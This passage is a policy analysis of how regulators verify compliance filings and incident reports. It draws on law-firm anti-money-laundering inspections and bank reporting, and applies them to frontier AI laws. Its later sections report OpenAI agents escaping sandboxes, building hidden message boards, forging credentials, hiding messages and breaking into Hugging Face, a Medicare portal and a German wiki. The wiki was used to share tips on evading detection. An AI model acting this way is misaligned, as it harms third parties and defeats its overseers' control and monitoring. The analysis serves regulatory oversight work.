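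An official in New York can check just as easily whether a developer's published transparency report contains every section the act requires, so DIGIT would gain little from a developer's declaration that its report is complete. DIGIT would gain more by reading the reports soon after developers publish them, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's.

### Whether firms followed their own documents

Law firms keep a file on each piece of work, and these files show what the firms do in practice. A file covered by the money laundering rules should contain proof of the client's identity, a risk assessment and, in many cases, evidence of where the client's money came from.

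For the SRA's *Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Visits 2019-2020* (2020), inspectors visited 74 firms, in person or, once the pandemic began, remotely. They asked each firm's compliance officer what staff were supposed to do. They also met two lawyers at each firm, chosen on the day, and opened two files from each. In many files, the work did not match the written policy or the officer's account of it. Twenty-nine percent of files had no risk assessment.

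In one case the proof of identity was "probably" on another file, which nobody could find. In another, the client was an Iranian with a prominent public role, or close to someone with one, and had dealings in several offshore jurisdictions. The law required extra checks on such a client, but the firm had written in its notes that it did not need to make any.

The next year's visits produced similar results. At 22 of 69 firms, the files contradicted the firm's policy and what its compliance officer had told inspectors. Nearly every firm had a good written policy on verifying identity, yet 50 of the 241 files the SRA examined under its revised procedure lacked adequate proof.

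The SRA's later review, *Firms have more to do to identify and manage money laundering risks*, found that 28 of the 30 firms inspected had a process for assessing the risk of each client or piece of work. But fewer than half of the files contained a written assessment, and staff had completed only three-quarters of those properly. If the SRA had asked these firms to declare whether they had a process, 28 could truthfully have said yes, even though fewer than 38% of the files contained a properly completed assessment.

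Of the 5,873 files the SRA reviewed in the year to April 2025, 16% had no risk assessment or an incomplete one, according to Legal Futures' *A third of law firms non-compliant with AML rules*. Another 39% had ineffective assessments, for example because the lawyer had considered risks to the running of the firm instead of the risk of money laundering. The following year, the share with missing or inadequate assessments fell to 9%. However, Rose reported that in 18% of files, staff had collected documents about the source of the client's money without scrutinising them, a failure that an official who only checked for the documents would have missed.

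In the year to April 2025, the SRA rated 96 of 317 firms (30%) non-compliant after an on-site inspection and 174 of 516 (34%) after a desk review. The firms in the two groups may have differed, so these rates don't show that desk reviews are stricter. But SRA staff read client files in both, and it seems that a regulator can find a good deal of bad practice without a visit if the practice leaves records that the regulator can obtain.

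Visits also let inspectors compare a compliance officer's explanation of the procedure with the files, and so learn whether the person who would sign a declaration knows what staff really do.

For an AI developer, the equivalent of a law firm's client file is the set of records behind a model release. A developer releases far fewer models than a law firm has clients, so an official could read a full year's records if DIGIT could obtain them.

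### What firms report about their own violations

A self-audit requires more of a firm than a declaration does, because the firm has to look for its own violations and report them. To compare self-audits with its own inspections, Norway's environmental agency randomly assigned firms to one or the other. The two groups should therefore have broken the rules about equally often to begin with, which removes the selection problem that makes the SRA's figures so hard to interpret.

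The inspectors found more violations than firms had reported in their self-audits. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, a Statistics Norway discussion paper (Telle, 2012), took this as evidence of "evasive reporting". The journal version (Telle, 2013) called it "under-reporting". The milder term seems safer, because the number of violations alone does not show why firms reported fewer. Some may have hidden violations, while others may have lacked an inspector's skill in finding them.

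The experiment also tested whether firms comply more when they expect to be checked. Compliance did not change when the agency announced more frequent audits, but an actual audit substantially raised a firm's later compliance, probably because a busy manager is more likely to remember an inspector's visit than a general warning. The experiment was small, so it could have missed a modest effect of the announcement, but the SRA's August 2022 notice to law firms also seems to have achieved little.

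What firms choose to report may also be unrepresentative. American companies can reduce their penalties by disclosing environmental violations they discover themselves. Those disclosed under that policy tended to be fairly minor and were more likely to concern reporting duties than emissions.

This is a reason for DIGIT to be cautious about the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. A developer that reports two late forms and a mislabelled test may be careful and safe, or it may have reported only what it was comfortable admitting. There are too few companies for a randomised experiment, but officials could check a random sample of days at each one, so that the company couldn't influence which days they see. If an official checked 20 random days from a year of access logs and found an unapproved copy of the weights on three of them, they could reasonably estimate that this happened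 on about 15% of days, with a wide margin of error.

### Why firms declare falsely

Some firms that falsely declare compliance are lying. Others misunderstand the duty, and many have the right document but don't follow it. The declarations can look identical in all three cases, but a regulator that treats every false declaration as a lie will focus on threats, which don't help confused or disorganised firms.

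Lying is the hardest of the three to prove. Even at the firms that had no assessment until the SRA asked for one, the compliance officer may have assumed that a colleague had written it. Comparing two parties' records can also fail to expose deliberate evasion if both benefit from the lie. In Norway, employers report their staff's wages to the tax authorities, which usually works well. But *Collusive Tax Evasion by Employers and Employees*, which used randomly assigned on-site audits among 2,462 firms, provides evidence that some employers and workers cooperate to evade tax. A developer and a cloud provider that owns part of it might have a similar reason to submit matching false reports.

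Regulators usually deter false declarations with a realistic chance of detection and a serious penalty. When the declaration is about a document, a simpler method is to make the firm attach it. The SRA could have required all 6,500 firms to upload their assessments and then read only a few hundred. A firm without an assessment would have had to admit it, miss the deadline or write one quickly, and the dates stored in the file might have exposed a late one. A hurried assessment is not worth much, but the SRA would have learned in February 2020 what it took years to discover through inspections.

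Some firms seem to have misunderstood what was required rather than lied about it. In 2019, 40 firms sent the SRA a document that plainly was not what it had asked for, which a firm trying to deceive the regulator would be unlikely to do. Firms also seem to have misunderstood the duty to carry out an independent audit of money laundering controls. During the 2019–20 visits, several gave inspectors an audit that did not mention money laundering rules, 21 relied on accreditation schemes that mostly did not cover the subject properly, and four had not heard of the duty.

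Honest confusion can also make a firm do more than it has to. The law lets firms use simpler checks for low-risk clients, but 47 of the 74 firms told the SRA that they never did so, and some said the option seemed too vague or risky. A firm that does too much in some areas and too little in others is probably confused, but an official should be more suspicious if all of a firm's errors save it money.

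Some firms did not realise that their work brought them under the money laundering rules, and many left services out of their risk assessments. The SRA found these omissions without visiting the firms, by comparing each assessment with the firm's website and the information it gave when renewing its permission to practise.

Regulators can reduce misunderstanding by asking firms for facts they can look up. A firm must know the law and apply it to itself to answer "Do you have a compliant risk assessment?" It only has to open the document to answer "On what date did you last change your risk assessment, and on which page does it discuss your overseas clients?" In 2019, 64% of the firms had used a template for their risk assessment, and these assessments were generally worse, because many firms had copied the text without thinking about their own business.

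Frontier developers have large legal departments and can call DIGIT if they are unsure what a form means, so simple ignorance should be rare. The similar problem for them is that a framework can be ambiguous, and OpenAI and the Midas Project read one differently. Specific questions would help with this too. An official will learn more by asking "Which safeguards did you apply to this model, and from what date?" than by asking whether the developer followed its framework.

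The third problem, a sound policy that staff did not follow, was the most common in the client files. Threats or clearer wording would not have helped much, because the compliance officers often seem to have believed what they told inspectors about the policy. Someone has to compare the policy with what staff do before the officer signs the declaration.

There is some evidence that independent audits make a difference. Of the 69 firms in the 2020–21 visits, 49 had not carried one out. The SRA sent eight firms for investigation and put 15 on a formal plan to correct serious problems, and it noted that all 23 lacked an independent audit function. On those numbers, 47% of the firms without an audit had serious problems, compared with none of the other 20. Audits probably do not explain the whole difference, because well-run firms are more likely to commission them and the SRA may have counted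 the lack of one as a problem in itself. But the difference is large, and it has a simple explanation, since an auditor who opens a dozen files will notice that the forms are missing.

Firms can also make it impossible for staff to skip a step. The SRA criticised systems that let a lawyer accept a client's money or move to the next stage of a transaction before anyone had completed the checks. It praised firms whose software would not issue a bill until the proof of identity was on file. A developer could likewise build its deployment system so that no model goes live until the required test results and approvals are recorded in it. An official could then verify the statement "we tested every model before release" by examining how that one system works and who has the authority to override it.

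## Making developers report incidents

An official who doubts a declaration can ask for the records behind it, but may not know that an incident has happened unless the developer reports it. Legislators who require incident reports must decide which events count, when the time limit for reporting starts, and what happens to a company that reports. A badly designed duty can produce too few reports or more than officials have time to read, and bank supervisors have experienced both.

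### Three choices in a duty to notify

A legislature can require companies to report when they suspect a problem or only after harm has occurred. An American bank must generally report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime. The frontier AI laws mostly require a report only after somebody has been killed or injured. Officials receive fewer false alarms that way, but they also receive few reports and lose the early warnings that could help them prevent the harm.

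The reporting deadline could run from when the event happens, when the company notices the first sign of it, or when the company concludes that it must report. Counting from the event is unfair to a company that could not have known about it, while counting from the conclusion gives the most time to the company that investigates most slowly. American banks have 30 days from when they first detect facts that may justify a report, or 60 if they cannot identify a suspect. New York's rule for AI developers is similar, since a reasonable belief is enough to start the 72-hour period.

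Reporting an incident can also harm the developer that reports it. American law protects a bank from being sued by a customer it reports. Similar protection would do little for an AI developer, whose report usually describes its own failure and who worries about how the regulator, the victims and the press will respond. A promise of lower penalties for companies that report themselves would ease only some of these worries.

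### How heavy fines can make reports less useful

American firms filed about 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in the year to September 2024, according to FinCEN, which receives them. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of them about their activity in 2017. That year, they reviewed about 16 million computer alerts and filed more than 640,000 reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of the reports.

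The economist Előd Takáts explained how this can happen in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, a bank sees its customers' transactions but is never certain which involve money laundering. It can report a transaction to the government, which has limited resources to investigate. If the government later proves that an unreported transaction was laundering, it fines the bank, but there is no fine for reporting an innocent customer.

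The bank therefore compares the cost of filing a report with the fine it might avoid. In a simplified version of the model, it files whenever

probability of laundering × chance of discovery without a report × fine > cost of filing

Suppose a report costs a bank $200 to prepare and the authorities would discover 5% of unreported laundering by other means. If the fine for not reporting laundering is $20,000, the bank reports any transaction it thinks has more than a 20% chance of being laundering, because 0.2 × 0.05 × $20,000 = $200. If the government raises the fine to $1 million, the bank reports any transaction with more than a 0.4% chance.

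Suppose the bank has 100 transactions that each have a 30% chance of being laundering, and 10,000 that each have a 1% chance. Under the low fine it reports only the first group, which contains about 30 cases of laundering. Under the high fine it reports all 10,100, which contain about 130. But if the government can investigate only 100 reports and cannot tell the strong ones from the weak, it will catch about one launderer under the high fine, compared with about 30 under the low fine.

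A bank that reports every transaction gives investigators no more guidance than one that reports none. It also has little reason to monitor its customers carefully, since it will report them whatever it finds. Takáts suggested lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report. But the fines can't fall to zero, or banks would have no reason to report.

He found American data from around 2001 consistent with the model. Fines rose and banks filed many more reports, while prosecutions for money laundering fell. The evidence is suggestive at best, because federal investigators were also moving to counter-terrorism then.

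The model's weakest assumption is that investigators cannot tell good reports from bad ones. They often start with a suspect and search the reports for that person's name, so a report that looked worthless when the bank filed it may later prove useful. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed staff at six law enforcement agencies and estimated that more than 72% of the staff had used reports filed under the bank secrecy laws in investigations between 2015 and 2018. The 4% follow-up rate misses much of this use because investigators can search a database of reports without contacting the bank.

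Excess reports thus do the most harm when officials rely on reports as warnings. An archive can hold millions of reports without much trouble, but AI incident reports are mainly warnings, because an official who reads one a year late can do little about the model involved.

American regulators have tried to reduce defensive filing. In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking agencies told banks that they do not have to document every decision not to file. Banks had often documented these decisions to protect themselves from examiners, and for some banks filing must have been easier.

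### How TD Bank reported too little

A large bank can miss serious money laundering even when millions of reports arrive each year. In October 2024, TD Bank, the American arm of one of Canada's largest banks, pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme and to conspiring to commit money laundering. The bank and its parent agreed to pay about $3 billion to the Justice Department and regulators.

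The Justice Department found that TD Bank left 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD accounts. One network moved more than $470 million of that, much of it in cash that associates of its leader carried into branches. The leader gave bank employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. Staff at several levels had noticed problems, but for years the bank held down its compliance budget and made few changes to its monitoring.

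Takáts's fines work only on transactions that a bank examines, and TD saved money by not examining most of its transactions. A higher fine for unreported suspicions might have made TD's staff file more reports on the 8% they could see. For the rest, regulators had to enforce the separate duty to monitor.

The frontier AI laws contain a weaker version of that duty. They require a large developer to describe in its framework how it identifies critical safety incidents, but they let the developer decide how much of its own activity to monitor. OpenAI found in July 2026 that this choice can matter a lot.

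### The attack on Hugging Face

In May 2026 OpenAI was training several research models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a model can reach. Many of the sandboxes had no internet access. The models could install software through Artifactory, a program OpenAI hosted internally to store software packages. They learned to use it as a message board by leaving files there for one another. They then found a way to make Artifactory fetch pages from the internet for them.

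OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw some of this in late May. But the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know about the message board or its significance. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents knocked out Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the message board as a side effect, and resumed testing the models' hacking skills.

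In one of those tests, ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, so it could measure the models' full ability. By 8 July the agents had regained internet access and built a new message board. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. On 11 July they broke into its servers using two previously unknown software flaws and login credentials they had found exposed online. They spread through its systems the next day.

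Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it without OpenAI's help and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and the company linked its agents to the attack the next day. It told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

OpenAI had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. The company later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

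Some officials appear to have learned of the attack when the public did. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had found out from a corporate blog post, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI contacted American authorities first. A coalition of 15 states later demanded more information from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026).

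### Whether California's law required a report

California's definition of a critical safety incident has four clauses. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments to the bill limited some categories to incidents that actually result in harm. This change excluded most of what happened in July.

**Stolen or altered weights.** The law covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights if it leads to death or bodily injury. OpenAI's account describes no theft of weights, and nobody was hurt, so this clause did not apply.

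OpenAI had lost control of its agents in any ordinary sense. But the reporting clause, as the California State Assembly sets it out, covers only a loss of control "causing death or bodily injury". Under that wording, an agent could shut down a company for a month without triggering the duty to report, if nobody was killed or injured.

**Catastrophic harm.** Developers must report harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises. *California SB 53* (2025) defines such a risk partly by the model's conduct, which can include a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or an escape from its developer's control, and the agents did both. The risk must also be that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The more natural reading is that a catastrophic risk has materialised only when a catastrophe has occurred,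 though a lawyer could argue that some harm from a dangerous cyberattack is enough, even if the damage stays far below those figures.

The clause on deceiving the developer covers a model that uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that "demonstrates materially increased" catastrophic risk, in the wording quoted by the law firm Goodwin (2025). It does not require an injury, and it exempts evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour.

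The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but it is less clear whether they did so by deception, since controls can be bypassed without deceiving anyone. The best evidence of deception is that they forged administrator credentials on 13 July and hid messages in directory names. OpenAI described the attack as a "warning shot" about loss of control, so it would have had some difficulty arguing that the episode revealed no greater risk.

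KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too generous to OpenAI. The company designed the test to get its models to hack software it had supplied, but they hacked OpenAI and another company instead. If the exclusion covered anything a model does during a hacking test, a developer could avoid reporting its most dangerous escapes as long as they happened during one.

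This problem doesn't arise for the events of May and June, because the agents first built the message board during training. But the agents mostly wrote ordinary files in a shared program, which looks less like deception than the forged credentials in July. OpenAI could therefore argue credibly that neither episode was reportable, although an official could reasonably disagree. California keeps incident reports out of its public records, so outsiders can't check whether a developer filed one as a precaution.

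### The same attack under three laws

New York's law was not yet in force in July 2026. If the same attack happened on the same dates in 2027, the developer could make the same arguments against reporting as in California, but would have less time to make them. New York's four clauses (reproduced in full by IRMI, an insurance and risk management publisher) match California's on every relevant point.

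In Europe, the developer would argue that the model was never on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably fell outside the AI Act's reporting duty, because the act exempts research and testing before a model's release. OpenAI blamed the attack mainly on an internal research model that it never intended to release. Küsters points out that developers run their most demanding tests before release, so the exemption covers the period when officials most need to hear about failures. In aviation, by contrast, independent investigators also look into accidents on test flights.

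But the exemption may not cover everything that happened. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI distinguished from the unreleased model, also took part. Its agents copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If OpenAI had already put GPT-5.6 Sol on the European market, it could not easily call the whole attack pre-release research.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
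| **Most likely ground for a report** | Deceiving the developer | Deceiving the developer | Serious cybersecurity breach, under the code of practice |
| **Best argument against reporting** | The agents were hacking, not deceiving, and were in an evaluation | The same | The main model was never on the market |
| **Deadline if the clock starts on 20 July, when the developer links its agents to the attack** | 4 August | 23 July | 25 July |
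| **Deadline if the clock starts on 26 May, when an agent first reaches the internet** | 10 June | 29 May | Probably nothing to report yet |

OpenAI published its account on 21 July, before any of the July deadlines. A shorter deadline would have informed officials a day or two sooner at most. But a report on 29 May would have reached New York six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

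That earlier deadline depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. If an engineer on one team sees an agent on the internet and the security chief never hears of it, the company could say it had no reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. DIGIT could settle this with a rule that the deadline runs from when any employee responsible for safety or security has the facts, whether or not they have told anyone senior. Developers would then have a strong reason to fix their internal reporting, which OpenAI admitted was weak.

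### The Medicare portal and the German wiki

While training was under way in June, another OpenAI agent was researching Australian spending on medicine for an internal evaluation. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's website blocked its access to some data. The agent then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. The portal holds aggregate figures, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

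The break-in took place on 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra). OpenAI discovered it on 11 August, during a review of its agents' past activity, and notified the government on 10 September. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) put the delay at 84 days. For the first 54, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It attributed the other 30 to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

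A deadline that runs from discovery could have cut most of those 30 days, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery. The Australian government could not make up for that delay itself, because its own systems had missed the breach (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

OpenAI sent its notice to a public mailbox for tips about security flaws. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traced the government's response from emails and text messages released to parliament. Staff found the message about 36 hours later in a daily sweep, confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and took nine days in all to inform the prime minister's office. Some of this delay was the government's fault. A regulator that wants prompt reports should give companies an address that someone monitors around the clock, and tell that person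 whom to contact at any hour.

The break-in might not have qualified under California's definition. Nobody was hurt, and the agent got around an Australian agency's controls rather than its developer's. Australia has since signalled that it may require AI companies to report it when they mistakenly hack someone else.

Another case that spring caused even less visible harm. OpenAI's agents took over DseWiki, an old German programming site that they were only supposed to read, and wrote more than 18,000 posts. They used it to share answers and advice on escaping sandboxes and avoiding detection, according to the researchers who discovered them. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, only after Reuters had reported it. Fortune (2026) reported that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers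 had pressured anyone.

The company argued that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions. The argument is partly persuasive. The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that a takeover of an old wiki with no theft and no measurable harm does not fit neatly into any category in the European code.

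OpenAI nevertheless filed an incident report with the European Commission. The Commission would not say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so the public cannot judge whether OpenAI met the legal standard of reporting "without undue delay". The filing suggests that a company may report an event of doubtful status once journalists are asking about it. *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026) quotes Benifei urging the EU's AI Office to use its powers to examine models instead of relying on companies' own reports.

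### More than 80 losses of control

OpenAI told the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta included the figure in his complaint when he sued the company on 16 November. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) noted that this was more than either the company or outside researchers had disclosed publicly.

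The figure probably emerged from Bonta's investigation, because developers send their routine filings to the Office of Emergency Services, not to the attorney general. Bonta was already investigating the Hugging Face attack when he served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says he used the subpoena to ask "additional questions", which suggests that the two sides had already been in contact. OpenAI may have supplied the figure in response to the subpoena or earlier, but neither NPR nor IBTimes UK specifies which.

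IBTimes UK cautioned that the 80 cases were ones the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. Bonta's office says it can't tell how large the problem is because OpenAI has not answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

The complaint has no separate claim for failing to report an incident. It seeks a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, plus $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, though courts can count violations in other ways.

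OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit singles the company out. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour, and that it would continue to share information with the attorney general. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The case may affect what other developers are willing to disclose. OpenAI gave the state a number that then appeared in a complaint against it, so other companies' lawyers may advise them to answer only what the law requires. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling, so saying less did not obviously protect it.

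### Widening the definition without crying wolf

The figure of 80 also suggests that the present definition covers few incidents. None of OpenAI's publicly known incidents killed or injured anyone, so California's loss-of-control clause would not have required OpenAI to report any of them. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to widen the definition to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

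A wider definition could eventually cause the problem Takáts described. OpenAI's review covered billions of agent runs. If one run in ten million produced something that a cautious lawyer might call a loss of control, every billion runs would produce 100 such cases. A large fine for failing to report would encourage the lawyer to report them all. A developer could then hide one grave incident among 99 trivial ones without saying anything false.

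For now, the danger of too many reports is modest. A small office can read 80 reports from one company, and there are only a handful of large developers. The EU's AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Developers also have more reason than banks to stay quiet, so officials are more likely to receive too few reports than too many.

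Separating urgent events from routine ones could still reduce the risk of a flood of reports. A rule could give developers 72 hours to report any case in which an agent enters someone else's system without permission, gains administrator access to the developer's own systems, or disables its monitoring. Developers could log lesser escapes and send the log with their quarterly risk summaries. This rule would have required urgent reports of both the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins, without anyone having to decide whether an agent was being deceptive or a risk was catastrophic.

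### When only the company can see the event

Hugging Face saw the intruders on its own servers, and outside researchers found the posts on the German wiki, so officials would probably have heard about both incidents eventually, even if OpenAI had said nothing. But the government missed the Medicare break-in, and OpenAI found it only by searching its old records. If OpenAI had kept quiet, people outside the company might never have known about it.

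A duty to notify mainly affects companies that already look for such events but are undecided about reporting them. An employee who wants to report can point to a deadline, and an executive who wants to wait has to justify breaking the law. The duty also makes concealment riskier, because if an employee later tells the regulator, officials can prove a violation from the date on an internal message without proving that the incident did any damage.

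The threat of a fine does much less to reveal incidents that the developer has not noticed. It may even discourage a developer from searching its old records, if finding an incident starts a reporting deadline and failing to find one carries no penalty. Regulators could counter this by asking how the developer looks for incidents as well as what it has found. OpenAI now requires that the reasoning of all its models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol be monitored whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. DIGIT could ask each developer what share of its agents' runs it monitored in the last quarter, which behaviour the monitors search for, and how many alerts its staff investigated.

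It could also require a signed statement from any developer that has no incidents to report. A company whose statement was false could then face a penalty. But the value of a "no known incidents" statement depends on how well the developer monitors its runs. The statement is mildly reassuring if the developer monitors every run. If it monitors only 8% of them, the share of transactions that TD Bank monitored, an official learns almost nothing about the other 92%.

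## Checking filings without visiting the developer

An official who doubts a filing can do much to check it from her desk. She would normally start with the easiest check, comparing the filing with the developer's other documents. If something looks odd, she can ask the developer about it, look for records that someone else holds, and have scientists test the model if the public can use it. Employees and customers may also come forward at any point. These checks work well on statements about identity and documents. How well they work on statements about practice and events depends largely on whether anyone outside the company could see what happened.

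### Comparing a filing with other documents

An official can compare a filing with what the developer says elsewhere about the same models. A large developer publishes a framework and transparency reports for the American states, sends model reports to the EU's AI Office, and from 2028 will publish an audit report in Illinois. It also writes blog posts and job advertisements. Suppose a developer has reported the same modest risk from internal use in its quarterly summaries to New York for a year, but says on its blog that agents now write most of its code. Both statements may be accurate, but the official has good reason to ask when the developer last redid the assessment.

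The official also needs older versions of each document. Developers can edit or delete web pages, so DIGIT should save a dated copy of each document as soon as it appears. New York requires a developer to justify material changes to its framework, but the developer is the first to judge whether a change is material. A computer can compare two versions in less than a second and show the official every altered word.

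Checking filings without a visit works for documents and for facts about identity, such as owners and addresses. It exposes a false statement about what a developer does only if the developer contradicts itself, so one that repeats the same false statement in every filing will pass.

Officials can also notice what a company has not published. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and anyone can see whether a company has done so. In March 2026 an AI Office official said larger developers had been hesitant to share information, including through this summary (Bertuzzi 2026). In August the Commission sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries and had not joined its informal talks on compliance, according to Mondaq.

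The check on what a summary says is much weaker than the check that it exists. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the Commission will not audit the contents of summaries in detail, although it can act on complaints and on alerts from its scientific advisers. A developer that trained on a collection of pirated books could publish a summary that omits it. An official would probably learn of the omission only if a publisher found its own books in the model's answers.

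### The EU's first requests for information

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the AI Office's preferred first tool, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough. The office gained those powers on 2 August 2026 and used them within the month.

Reports disagree about the date of the AI Office's first requests for information. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported the requests on 26 August. The right date is probably 24 August, given in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post about the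 requests. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, published the post on the weekend of 29 August.

The requests on safety and security went to developers of some of the most advanced models, whom the Commission has not named. They covered four subjects:

- how the developer prevents people, or other AI systems, from stealing its models
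- what access it gives to outside experts who evaluate them
- what it did about those experts' safety recommendations
- how it monitors the use of a model after release

Nemko Digital lists these questions and treats the copyright requests, which went to more than 30 companies, as separate. A Commission spokesman seems to have used the same figure for both sets of requests combined, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer the safety questions.

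Most of the safety questions concern what developers do in practice, which a published framework describes only in general terms. A developer's reply to a request from the Commission is still its own account, but it is more specific, and the Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer. New York's attorney general can get similar information with a subpoena, but DIGIT has no comparable power.

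Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in Lisbon that every company had replied by November. The AI Office still sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, which took place in Europe, which models caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices afterwards, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

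Commission officials said in July that the two companies had told them about that month's break-ins before the public knew, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. That is hard to reconcile with Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a blog post, but he sits in the Parliament, and the Commission may not have told Parliament. By November the Commission had received incident reports but still lacked an overall picture. Virkkunen said it had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported.

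Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The companies could object that the AI Act exempts research and testing before release. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that a Commission official has argued that the act can apply when a model escapes from a test and affects the European market. If the companies won that argument, officials could lose their right to ask about the period before release, when outsiders can see least.

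### What a reply can leave out

A company can answer a request truthfully and still leave the official with a false belief. If an official asks whether a developer monitors its agents, the developer could reply that it has a monitoring system, which establishes only that a document or tool exists. It could attach logs only from its best-run team. Or it could say that it knows of no further incidents when nobody has looked for any.

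The wording of the request can make this harder. Suppose DIGIT asks a developer how many agent runs it had on each day from 3 to 9 May and how many of those the monitoring software read, and also asks for every alert from that week. The developer has to give figures that are either right or wrong, for dates it did not choose. If it reports 40,000 runs on Tuesday, of which 39,800 were monitored, DIGIT can ask about the other 200.

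Such a reply can still be false, because the company takes the figures from its own systems and an official in Albany cannot see whether it left out a whole group of machines. The omission could be an accident, but a deliberate one usually involves several employees who might later talk about it.

Officials also need time to read what they receive. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If ten developers each sent 2,000 pages and half of the unit read 100 pages a person each day, they would finish in about 11 working days, so the reading is manageable. Checking whether the pages are accurate takes much longer and requires evidence from somebody other than the developer.

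### The Danish tax experiment

The best evidence for the value of outside records comes from income tax. Danish employers report wages to the tax authorities, and banks report the interest they pay, so the authorities already know about this income if a taxpayer leaves it out. For other income, such as a self-employed carpenter's earnings, they often have only the taxpayer's word.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, measured how much tax people evaded on each kind of income. From a representative sample of more than 40,000 individual taxpayers, tax officials thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and deliberately did not audit the rest. The following year, randomly chosen people in both halves received a letter threatening an audit.

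Tax officials normally audit returns that look suspicious. The Danish auditors also examined ordinary returns, so their results avoid the bias in the SRA's checks on risky law firms.

The working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* found an evasion rate of 0.3% on income that a third party had reported, compared with 37% on income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported 95% of all income, but the other 5% accounted for almost nine-tenths of the evasion.

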